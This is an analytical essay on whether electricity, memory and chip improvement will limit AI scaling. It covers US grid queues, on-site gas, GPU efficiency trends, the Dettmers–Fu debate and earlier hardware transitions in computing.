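Before a power plant can join an American grid, engineers simulate the grid at peak demand to see whether the plant would overload any lines. They then estimate the cost of the necessary upgrades. If the developer accepts, the engineers plan the physical connection and give another quote. The two sides then sign an agreement and start the upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median wait for power plants rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Data centres go through a similar but separate queue.

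Grid operators handle connection requests in order of arrival and charge very little for them. Developers therefore apply early, and sometimes in several places for the same project. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies of projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build.

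By October 2025, data centres had asked to connect 143.5 GW to the main Texas grid, where record demand was 85.9 GW. Many of these requests are probably speculative, so the queue of requests is a poor guide to future demand, and it also causes delays. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that developers had requested tens of gigawatts in Texas but received approval for little more than 1 GW.

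Signed agreements don't guarantee a power plant either. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis article by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), reports that developers in PJM have dropped about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing full agreements. PJM is the largest American grid and serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. Permits accounted for 29% of changes to project milestones there, and supply-chain delays for 23%.

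Gas turbines and the large transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, so the wait may get longer in the near term.

Many communities also object to data centres. Legal Planet's *Making the Most of Data Centers* (2025) reports that local opposition had stalled sixteen projects and that more than 230 environmental groups had demanded a national moratorium on new data centres, largely because of rising electricity bills.

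### Energy shortage or slow delivery?

Spare capacity on the American grid is running out, at least at peak times. Grid operators plan for the hours when shortages are most likely, so they count only the power a plant can reliably supply then. A solar farm adds little if demand peaks after sunset. Four-hour batteries help at first, but once the grid has many of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

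Counted this way, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the US adds barely 15 GW of power a year. They expect data centres alone to add 21 GW of demand in 2026. By 2027, they think spare capacity will be negative, meaning that reserves will be smaller than operators require. In its auction for 2027–28, PJM already fell about 6.5 GW short of its target. (SemiAnalysis sells the models behind these forecasts.)

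But this shortage occurs at certain hours and in certain places. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress. The Texas grid also connects new plants faster than other American grids do, because it lets them start before all the upgrades are finished, provided they cut their output when the lines are overloaded.

China is adding generating capacity much faster than the US. Azhar cites the energy think tank Ember, which found that China added 355 GW in 2023 and the US added 29 GW. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum, but the gap is still very large. After touring China's AI hubs, the technology analyst Rui Ma reported that people there considered energy supply a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025).

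So the US has a problem delivering electricity, which money and better rules can reduce. The Malthusian argument could still hold, because it only requires supply to grow too slowly for a few years.

### Will power hold AI back?

CSIS argues that electricity supply will keep up. Under "Watt's Law", which CSIS coined and calls a rule of thumb, AI capability scales with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, including chips, memory, networks and software. CSIS concludes that power now limits new AI compute more than silicon does.

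Compute per second equals power times efficiency, but it also equals the number of chips times the speed of each chip. Both equations are always true, so neither shows which input is the bottleneck. To find that out, we have to look at which input companies can't buy enough of.

Some forecasters expect AI companies to struggle to buy power. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* estimates that AI could add 100 GW of demand worldwide by 2030, while new generating capacity in the US can take a decade to build. It warns that this mismatch could strain the grid or slow AI progress. McKinsey's *Powering AI* finds that the US is likely to face a short-term power shortage.

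Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. According to Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, the main reason is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably pay extra for power.

The figures for Abilene support this. Running 1.2 GW constantly for five years at the average American household price of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $8.4 billion, while the site costs at least $40 billion. Doubling the electricity price would raise the combined five-year cost by about 17%. Using the earlier H100 figures, which assumed cheaper electricity, the increase would be only 9%.

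AI companies have good reason to pay for expensive power if it arrives sooner, because delay costs them much more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that AI computing brings in tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt. Even at $10 billion, losing a year of operation would cost seven times as much as a year of electricity at household prices.

Outbidding other customers can move existing power to AI, but it doesn't create any, and it can raise everyone else's bills. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's finding that data centres contributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices across mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in the year to early 2026. If voters respond by blocking data centres, AI companies' willingness to pay more for power won't help much. Epoch AI's argument therefore depends on high prices bringing in new supply within a few years.

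### On-site gas

So far, most of the electricity supply added quickly has come from gas. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. The turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked.

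Kauf puts the American pipeline of on-site gas projects for data centres at 47 GW. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest a much higher figure, 40 GW or more by 2028, and expect on-site power to serve well over half of new American data centres from that year on.

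An isolated site needs more generating capacity than its average demand because some generators will be out of service and AI servers can change their power use by more than half their rated capacity within a second. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site gas requires 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses. At that rate, the 47 GW pipeline would support about 28–36 GW of data centres.

AI companies can reduce this cost by accepting more interruptions. Data centres traditionally aimed to run 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's AI sites aim for only 99%, or about 88 hours, and have no backup generators. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also report that fuel cells and gas engines from smaller suppliers made it far easier than many had feared to get around the shortage of large turbines.

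### Flexible demand

A data centre that can cut its consumption when the grid is busiest needs less new generating capacity. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. This equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a figure of roughly 100 GW from a Duke University report on the same idea, probably with data centres switched off for longer.

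This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's warning about spare capacity, because the warning concerns the busiest hours of the year and a flexible data centre would use the grid the rest of the time.

The trade looks very good for AI companies. A data centre that opens one month earlier gains about 8% of a year's computing and loses 0.25% a year by switching off. But operators would have to show that they can switch off reliably, and some local lines would still need upgrades. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. The IEA expects data centres to install 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, which could let them disconnect from the grid briefly without stopping work.

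### Nuclear power and data centres in orbit

Technology companies have signed many nuclear agreements. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) lists a 2024 deal between Google and a developer of small reactors, a nuclear agreement Amazon signed the same year, and Microsoft's plan to buy power from Three Mile Island. According to Development Docket's *IEA* (2026), a summary of the International Energy Agency's findings, conditional agreements between data centre operators and small-reactor projects grew from 25 GW to 45 GW in about a year.

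Conditional agreements do not guarantee new power plants. Azhar notes that a couple of the most recent large American reactors took more than a decade to start operating, while Chinese ones often take seven years or less from approval. Even at the Chinese pace, a reactor approved in 2026 would open around 2033. Existing reactors can help sooner, but most of their output was already going to other customers.

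Google is also exploring solar-powered data centres in space. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* describes the idea as speculative and as a response to the problem that companies can build data centres faster than they can get power for them. Satellites would not have to wait for a grid connection, and in a suitable orbit they would have almost constant sunlight.

A data centre in orbit has no air or water around it, so it can lose heat only by radiating it. A perfect radiator at 300 kelvin emits about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a 1 GW data centre would need about 1.1 square kilometres of two-sided radiator panels, plus about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. Nobody has built anything close to this size in orbit, so data centres there are very unlikely to make a noticeable difference to AI's power supply by 2030.

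### Why better efficiency may not reduce demand

Some power can be saved inside the data centre. According to the Los Angeles Times, Nvidia told Bloomberg that about 30% of the power entering data centres doesn't go to AI. Cooling uses much of it, and some is lost as heat when equipment converts the grid's high voltage to the low voltage chips need. If engineers eliminated all of this waste, the same supply could run about 43% more computing equipment. With power demand doubling every year, that would cover about six months of growth.

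Better chips and software save far more energy per task. S&P Global cites research showing that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. Together with the 40% annual improvement in chips, this makes AI about four times as energy-efficient each year, the same rate that Lovins gives. The IEA estimates ten times or more.

Total electricity consumption has still risen, because people now ask AI to do much more. If AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 while efficiency improved fourfold, they did about six times as much work. If we use the IEA's tenfold figure for efficiency instead, they did at least fifteen times as much. The IEA found that the number of users only tripled, but a request to an agent or a video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

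A rebound effect occurs when better efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it. AI's growth is only partly a rebound, since more capable models would have attracted users even at the old cost. But as long as companies want more compute than they can power, they will probably respond to a chip that uses half the energy by running twice as many chips instead of halving their electricity use.

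### Will memory run out first?

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory. The IEA reports that a shortage developed between late 2025 and early 2026 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Kauf lists memory, advanced packaging, turbines, transformers and grid connections among the bottlenecks for data centres.

NVIDIA's Rubin racks will eventually draw around 300 kilowatts each. If each rack holds 72 chips, like the current ones, a gigawatt would power about 240,000 chips with a total of 1.9 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A shortage of stacks would leave some of that power unused, and some finished chips would stay in storage if there weren't enough power to run them.

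Elon Musk predicted in 2026 that "very soon, maybe even later this year" the industry would make more chips than it could turn on. But the steep rise in memory prices suggests otherwise. Buyers would have less reason to pay so much for memory if they couldn't power the chips they already had, although some may be stockpiling for sites that open later.

Memory is therefore probably the tighter limit worldwide through 2027, even if power is tighter in parts of the US. A shortage of chips also slows the growth in electricity demand, which gives utilities time to catch up, though perhaps not enough. The wait for a turbine is three to four years, so many of those ordered in 2025 will arrive in 2028 or 2029. If memory becomes plentiful at the start of 2028, electricity could become the main bottleneck before those turbines are running.

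## Have AI chips stopped improving?

AI chips are still improving, though much more slowly than their advertised speeds suggest. From 2018 to 2025, the top speed of NVIDIA's best chip rose about 110-fold when measured in each chip's fastest number format, but only 18-fold in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit speed per watt rose about fivefold. Some of the largest gains came from changes that designers can make only once. In December 2025, the computer scientists Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu disagreed about how much room for improvement is left.

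### The exchange between Dettmers and Fu

Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and made his name with methods for running models on fewer bits per number. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. In a passage that Appel (2025), in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, reproduces, he complains that people discuss AGI and scaling like philosophical thought experiments and forget that "computation is physical". His argument about chips runs:

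1. Computers have to move data as well as calculate, and moving data takes time and energy.
2. GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018.
3. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as number formats with fewer bits.
4. Those features are nearly used up, so GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully.
5. Steady progress in AI needs exponentially more compute, which becomes unaffordable if chips stop getting better.
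6. Therefore only one or two years of scaling remain.

According to Sardari's *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, Dettmers expects a gradual shift from steady gains for steady spending to smaller gains at rapidly rising costs.

Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on low-level GPU software at the AI cloud company Together AI. He replied the same month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. As summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), his argument is:

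1. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak operations, and inference often uses less than 10%.
2. Developers can recover much of the unused capacity by designing software and hardware together, and by training with 4-bit numbers.
3. Today's models were trained on old hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips have yet to show their effect.
4. Therefore AI can get much more useful compute even if new chips are no better than current ones.

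Both could be largely right, since Dettmers is mainly concerned with how much better the next chip will be and Fu with how much more people can get from existing chips. Fu accepts that the physical constraints are real. The two discussed their essays in January 2026 on *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast. According to the show notes, they agreed that it is important to make AI useful and get people to use it, and both thought agents were already worth the effort of learning to manage them.

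### Chips since 2018

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. For the best chip of each year, peak 16-bit speed grew 69% a year, launch prices 23% and power 9%. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 38% a year and speed per watt 55%. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a similar Epoch AI figure for performance per dollar, 39% a year after inflation.

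These averages can't show whether performance per dollar peaked in 2018, because Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted one growth rate to the whole period. They also used 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. The trend therefore includes one-time gains from halving the number of bits and from adding tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Together these changes raised speed roughly tenfold.

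The V100, NVIDIA's best chip of 2018, already had 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores, so it is a fairer baseline for later chips. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications and Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for the B300.

| | V100 (2018) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Growth, 2018–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 18-fold |
| Speed in the fastest floating-point format | 125 (16-bit) | 2,000 (8-bit) | 14,000 (4-bit) | 112-fold |
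| Rated power (watts) | 300 | 700 | 1,100 | 3.7-fold |
| 16-bit operations per joule (trillion) | 0.42 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.9-fold |

If prices rose at the average rate of 23% a year, they roughly quadrupled over those seven years. The B300 would then perform about four times as many 16-bit operations per dollar as the V100, a gain of about 23% a year. So performance per dollar did not peak in 2018, at least for arithmetic.

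Dettmers is much closer to the truth about memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 5.6% a year for the best chips, or 2.7-fold over 18 years. At the rates above, 16-bit computing speed per dollar rose about 300-fold in the same time. Generating text depends mainly on bandwidth, so much of the fall in the hardware cost of generating text has had to come from storing numbers in fewer bits and from better software.

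The table also shows a slowdown. At 16 bits, operations per joule rose 3.4-fold between 2018 and 2022 but only 1.4-fold between 2022 and 2025.

### Why the answer depends on the measure

The number format makes the largest difference to measured growth. "Huang's law" describes very fast growth in GPU performance, but Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. Switching formats in this way nearly doubles the growth rate.

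NVIDIA's best chips have become slower since 2022 at 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 at that precision. NVIDIA has used the space on its chips for the short number formats that AI needs, so some of AI's gain has come from making the chips slower for other users.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat tensor cores. An Epoch AI study of hardware trends lists speeds with and without them separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two into one series, which is one reason their 16-bit growth rate is 26 to 37 percentage points higher than in earlier work. The combined series better shows what buyers gained, but the separate ones are better for forecasting because tensor cores can be introduced only once.

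Comparisons between chips also depend on what counts as one chip. A lithography machine can print only a limited area of silicon at a time, and the largest GPUs were already close to that limit. For Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, NVIDIA put two pieces of silicon, or dies, in each package. Each die of a B300 is only about 12% faster at 16 bits than a whole H100. Joining two dies is useful because data moves quickly between them, but it takes twice the silicon.

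Counting whole racks adds to the confusion. SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA planned to call its first Rubin rack NVL144, counting dies, although it held 72 GPU packages like the previous rack. NVIDIA has since gone back to NVL72. Anderson (2026) argues in *The Reticle Limit* that a marketed 30-fold improvement between generations is about 18-fold without a one-time accounting trick, and that the underlying hardware improved by 47%. The 47% matches the gain given earlier in 8-bit operations per watt from the H100's generation to Blackwell, so he may be using the same data. Customers can still gain more than 47% from a new rack, because faster links between chips and shorter number formats also speed up their models.

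Finally, the GPU is only part of a system's cost. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full cost of a system of 100,000 H100s at $4–5 billion, or about $45,000 for each 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. It forecasts that OpenAI's Abilene site will have 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, with a combined speed of about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The site should cost well over $40 billion, or at least $36,000 for each 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These figures are rough and may not cover quite the same things, but they imply that the full cost of 16-bit compute fell by at most a fifth in about two years.

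### Where the gains came from

In Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk at an annual chip conference, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally broke down a thousandfold rise in the inference speed of a single GPU over about ten years:

| Source of gain | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Number formats with fewer bits (32 to 8) | 16 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 |
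| Smaller transistors (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

The four factors multiply to 1,000. Smaller transistors contributed a factor of only 2.5, or less than 10% a year. This supports Dettmers's argument, because the other three gains are much harder to repeat.

Cutting the number of bits from 32 to 8 gave a factor of 16 because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. With a quarter of the bits, it needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry. But other parts of the chip don't shrink as fast, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed usually only doubles when the number of bits halves.

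Chips use less energy per calculation when each instruction does more arithmetic, because the energy overhead of an instruction is fixed. By Dally's figures, fetching an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. A chip that fetches an instruction for each multiplication and addition therefore spends 95% of its energy on overhead. A tensor-core instruction uses about 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so overhead is about a fifth of the total, and eliminating it would save no more than that.

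Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's version, introduced in 2020, can double the speed if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. Developers have to force a model's parameters into this pattern without making the model worse, so the doubling is often only theoretical.

Between the V100 and the B300, 16-bit speed rose 18-fold. Both chips have tensor cores and the comparison uses the same number of bits, so neither adding tensor cores nor using fewer bits explains the rise. Power rose 3.7-fold and efficiency, or speed per watt, rose 4.9-fold, which multiply to 18. The efficiency gain was about 25% a year and came from smaller transistors and better circuits, including larger tensor cores. So even without new number formats, chips improved at a useful rate, though at about half the 55% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured over the longer period.

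### Why lower precision runs out

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. The usual 4-bit floating-point format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. A model's parameters don't naturally fall on these values, so the chip multiplies each small block of parameters by a shared number, called a scale.

Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.06. With a scale of 0.01, the chip stores it as 6. A second parameter, 0.024, would be 2.4, which rounds to 2, so the chip reads it back as 0.02, an error of 17%. A 2-bit format with only −1, 0 and 1 would need a scale of 0.06, and the second parameter would round to 0.

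Models can be rounded to fewer bits with little loss of accuracy. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, changed accuracy from 85% to 84% on one test of knowledge, from 81% to 80% on another, and from 89% to 91% on a mathematics competition. But the choice of 4-bit format matters. In a training comparison, a rival format called MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same error, so it would have to process tokens 36% faster to finish in the same time.

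NVFP4 stores a scale for each block of 16 numbers, and MXFP4 for each block of 32. The scale takes 8 bits, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number rather than 4. A 2-bit format with the same block size as NVFP4 would use 2.5 bits, so it would reduce memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. Smaller blocks would make the rounding more accurate, but the extra scales would reduce the saving further.

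Numerical precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1. If each halving doubled the speed, chips would become four times as fast, about the same gain as four years of improvement at 40% a year. That is an upper limit, because each halving would probably make models less accurate or require more parameters. The two halvings from 16 bits to 4 took NVIDIA four years, from the A100's generation in 2020 to Blackwell in 2024.

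Losing this source of improvement would hurt inference in particular, because shorter numbers also reduce the data a chip must move. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model serving one user on an H100, memory bandwidth limits the speed to 48 tokens a second. Faster tensor cores wouldn't raise that limit, but going from 8 bits per parameter to NVFP4's 4.5 would raise it to 85.

### How much unused capacity can developers recover?

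Fu's figure of 20% depends on which peak speed is used. Together AI gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example, but Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, calculates about 37% utilisation for the same training run. DeepSeek's published figures give roughly 34%, or a little more if the operations for attention are included. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took about 2.66 million chip-hours, in which chips with a 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could have done 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

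But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation is about 18%. So both figures are probably right, and the 18% figure is lower because DeepSeek didn't get the full benefit of the faster format.

Faster arithmetic lowers a chip's utilisation even when it speeds up the job. Suppose a chip spends 40% of its time calculating and 60% waiting for data. If its arithmetic becomes twice as fast, the same job takes 20 + 60 = 80% as long, so it runs 1.25 times as fast. But the chip now calculates for only 20/80 of the time, so utilisation falls from 40% to 25%. The apparent room for improvement has grown because the chip's peak speed rose, and software can use it only by reducing the wait.

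This effect is large for inference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew 30% a year faster than memory bandwidth on the best chips. If bandwidth limits a program's speed, the share of the best chip's capacity it uses falls by about 23% a year. A program that used 10% in one year would use only 2.7% five years later, even if the software were just as efficient. Much of Fu's unused inference capacity is therefore another measure of the memory wall.

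Some of the waiting is still avoidable. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips have to exchange tokens at every layer. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (jianyuh, 2026) explains how the developers of the newer DeepSeek-V4 split this exchange into small pieces that run at the same time as the arithmetic. They found that communication within a layer takes less time than computation, so all of it can happen during the computation. This can at most double the speed, because it removes only the communication time, which was less than half of the layer's total.

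Developers can also use 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, ran 1.9 times as fast with NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, as with 8-bit numbers. Fu counts this as unused potential, while Dettmers counts 4-bit arithmetic among the one-off features that are running out.

If better software doubled the utilisation of a run like DeepSeek-V3's and 4-bit training gave another factor of 1.9, the chips would do almost four times as much work. That would save a lot of money, but training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so the gain would cover only about ten months of growth.

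Software alone can reduce the energy used for inference. *DeepSeek V4* (2026) cites tests by SemiAnalysis on NVIDIA's B200 in which output rose from about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt on the day of the model's release to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. The hardware was the same, so software cut the energy per token from about 3.3 joules to about 2. Part of this gain came from adapting the software to an unfamiliar model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that on the first day, software for some other chips could not run the model in its original format or did not work across several machines. Early gains of this kind probably won't continue at the same rate.

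Managing memory better can help as much. Sardari reports that PagedAttention, which stores each user's KV cache in small blocks wherever there is space, can raise output two- to fourfold. Because less memory is reserved but unused, the chip can serve more users each time it reads the parameters.

Larger batches also help. Solmaz notes that serving one user at a time can cost up to a thousand times as much per token. But once reading each user's own cache makes up most of the cost, better software for the same model can do little, and developers have to change the model itself.

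### Do models lag behind the hardware?

The dates of chips and training runs support Fu's claim that models lag behind the hardware. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, a chip from 2020. In 2024, developers trained Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 on about 100,000 H100s, a chip from 2022. The Blackwell site in Abilene has the same two-year lag.

Developers start using new chips early. Lockwood (2026), who supported a very large training run at Microsoft, recalls in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that such runs used some of the first GPUs off the production line, which nobody had really tested. Most of the delay is probably the time it takes to manufacture enough chips and build a site for them. Untested hardware may also help explain why utilisation was low.

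Abilene should be about 11 times as fast as the clusters of 2024. It has about 4.5 times as many chips, and each chip is about 2.5 times as fast, mostly because each package contains two dies. So the compute Fu expects is real, but it depends more on money, electricity and factory output than on better chips. If chips had stopped improving in 2025, the effect on models would not have been visible until about 2027.

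### Rubin and the two forecasts

Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell, started shipping in August 2026, eight months after Dettmers's essay. It is the first real test of his claim that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully, and the evidence so far is against him. According to the second-hand SemiAnalysis figures given earlier, Rubin performs 83% more 8-bit operations per watt than Blackwell, a larger gain than Blackwell made over its predecessor. Memory bandwidth also grew faster than its long-run average of 30% a year.

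Performance per dollar may have improved less, because high-bandwidth memory has become more expensive and Rubin uses a lot of it. Dettmers's original claim was about cost, so he could still be partly right. His forecast of one or two more years of scaling ends between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. The forecast would look much better if the generation after Rubin offered no more 8-bit operations per dollar than Rubin.

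NVIDIA has also started to use a different kind of chip for some steps of text generation. Its Groq 3 LPX system combines 256 chips that keep their data in on-chip SRAM, and it works alongside Rubin GPUs, which read prompts and handle attention. The system's total memory bandwidth is 40,000 TB/s, about 28 times that of a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, but it can hold only 128 GB. Dettmers was right that moving data is the GPU's weak point, and NVIDIA's response suggests that an incumbent can work around it without waiting for GPUs to improve.

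Scaling would not end in a year or two just because chips stopped improving. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year while performance per dollar grows only 1.39-fold, so developers' spending on compute must be growing about 3.6-fold. If spending kept growing at that rate, compute would still grow 3.6-fold a year without better chips. Scaling would slow far more if spending levelled off while chips kept improving at 39% a year, because developers would then need almost five years to get the increase in compute that they now get in one.

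## What happened at earlier limits in computing?

Computers have moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, each time because the older technology was too slow, too unreliable or too hard to assemble. The new technology usually took seven to twelve years from its first working computer to become the standard choice. Over the same decades, several well-funded rivals to silicon failed. Computing kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising in 2004 because designers ran more silicon transistors in parallel, which didn't require a new hardware paradigm.

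### From relays to GPUs

A relay is a switch that uses an electromagnet to move a metal contact, which takes milliseconds. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer from 1944, did about three additions a second. A vacuum tube has no moving parts, and ENIAC, finished in 1945 with about 18,000 tubes, did 5,000 additions a second. But ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts, and a tube failed every day or two.

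The Economist's *AI has returned chipmaking to the heart of computer technology* (2025) describes vacuum tubes as "fragile and finicky" and semiconductor parts as sturdier. The problem with transistors was that workers had to wire tens of thousands of them together. An integrated circuit avoids this by forming the components and their connections on one piece of silicon.

In the table, the dates when each technology became the usual choice are rough judgements.

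| New technology | Main limit of the old one | First device | First computer | Usual choice for new machines | Years from first computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum tubes | Slow moving contacts | 1906 | 1939 (prototype) | about 1951 | 12 |
| Transistors | Heat and burnt-out tubes | 1947 | 1953 | about 1960 | 7 |
| Integrated circuits | Too many hand-made connections | 1958 | 1961 | about 1971 | 10 |
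| GPUs, for AI | Few calculations at a time | 1999 | 2004 (first neural network) | about 2013 | 9 |

GPUs show how long a hardware change takes even when the factories stay the same, though they are not a new hardware paradigm in the sense used here. If a new kind of AI hardware followed this timing and first ran in a working computer in 2026, it would become the usual choice between 2033 and 2038.

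Some changes take much longer. Engineers at Fairchild described CMOS in 1963. It used little power but was slow, so IBM kept building its mainframes with faster bipolar transistors until those chips became too hot to develop further. IBM's first CMOS mainframes came out in 1994 and were slower than its best bipolar ones. Later CMOS models overtook the bipolar machines in about 1998, 35 years after CMOS was invented.

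Shortages drove only some of these changes. Bell Labs was looking for something better than the tubes and relays in its telephone network when it invented the transistor, and the wiring problem pushed engineers towards integrated circuits. But designers built GPUs for video games, and AI researchers later found that GPUs suited neural networks. The GPU's history fits Schumpeter's own account better than it fits the idea that scarcity leads people to find a solution.

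### After the end of Dennard scaling

Between 1989 and 2004, the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose from 33 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or about 37% a year. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that if chips kept developing the same way, their heat per unit area would match a nuclear reactor's by 2005 and a rocket nozzle's by 2010. He was right that this couldn't continue. Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, and Asterisk describes clock speeds as flat since that year. At the old growth rate, they would have passed 2,000 GHz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 GHz.

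Parallel processors avoided the problem because a chip's power use rises much faster than its speed. In the formula given earlier, power is proportional to C × V² × f. Within a limited range, a chip running at a lower frequency can also run at a lower voltage. If designers cut both by 20%, power falls to 0.8³, or 51% of what it was. Two such processors together use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times as much work.

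GPUs take this much further. An H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, about half the speed of the 2004 Pentium 4, but has almost 17,000 arithmetic units for 32-bit numbers. It can perform about 60 trillion 32-bit operations a second, compared with about 15 billion for the Pentium 4, but uses six times as much power. Operations per joule therefore rose about 650-fold in 18 years, or 43% a year. Part of the gain came from smaller transistors, and part from leaving out circuitry that an ordinary processor needs to run a single sequence of instructions quickly.

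Only some programs benefited. If a share s of a program has to run step by step, n processors can speed it up by at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, a program in which 5% of the work can't be done in parallel can never run more than 20 times as fast, however many processors it uses. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook, the speed of a single processor core grew by 52% a year until 2003 but by only 3.5% a year between 2015 and 2018. Neural networks avoided this slowdown because nearly all their work is matrix multiplication, which splits easily into parallel pieces.

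The pessimists were right about clock speeds but would have been wrong to conclude that computing had to stop growing. Still, this gives little support to the Schumpeterian view, because the solution used the same transistors, factories and separation of memory from processor, and was mostly available before anyone needed it. It looks more like steady improvement within a paradigm, and it left the industry with the memory wall and rising power use that Malthusians now cite.

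### Rivals that failed

A list of successful changes makes replacement look inevitable. At least three serious attempts to replace silicon logic failed.

IBM worked on superconducting computers from the 1960s. Their switches, called Josephson junctions, change state in a few picoseconds and use very little energy, but they must be kept in liquid helium at about −269 °C. The early junctions tended to crack when engineers cooled and rewarmed them, and IBM struggled to make memory fast enough for them. Silicon improved in the meantime, and IBM ended the main programme in 1983 because the remaining advantage over silicon didn't seem worth the trouble.

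Electrons move several times faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon, so Seymour Cray, the leading supercomputer designer of his time, chose it for the Cray-3. His company installed one machine, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide has no natural insulating oxide as good as silicon's, and positive charges move slowly in it. Both problems make it hard to build the paired transistors that keep CMOS chips cool. Gallium arsenide wafers are also brittle and expensive. The material did succeed in lasers and mobile phone radio amplifiers.

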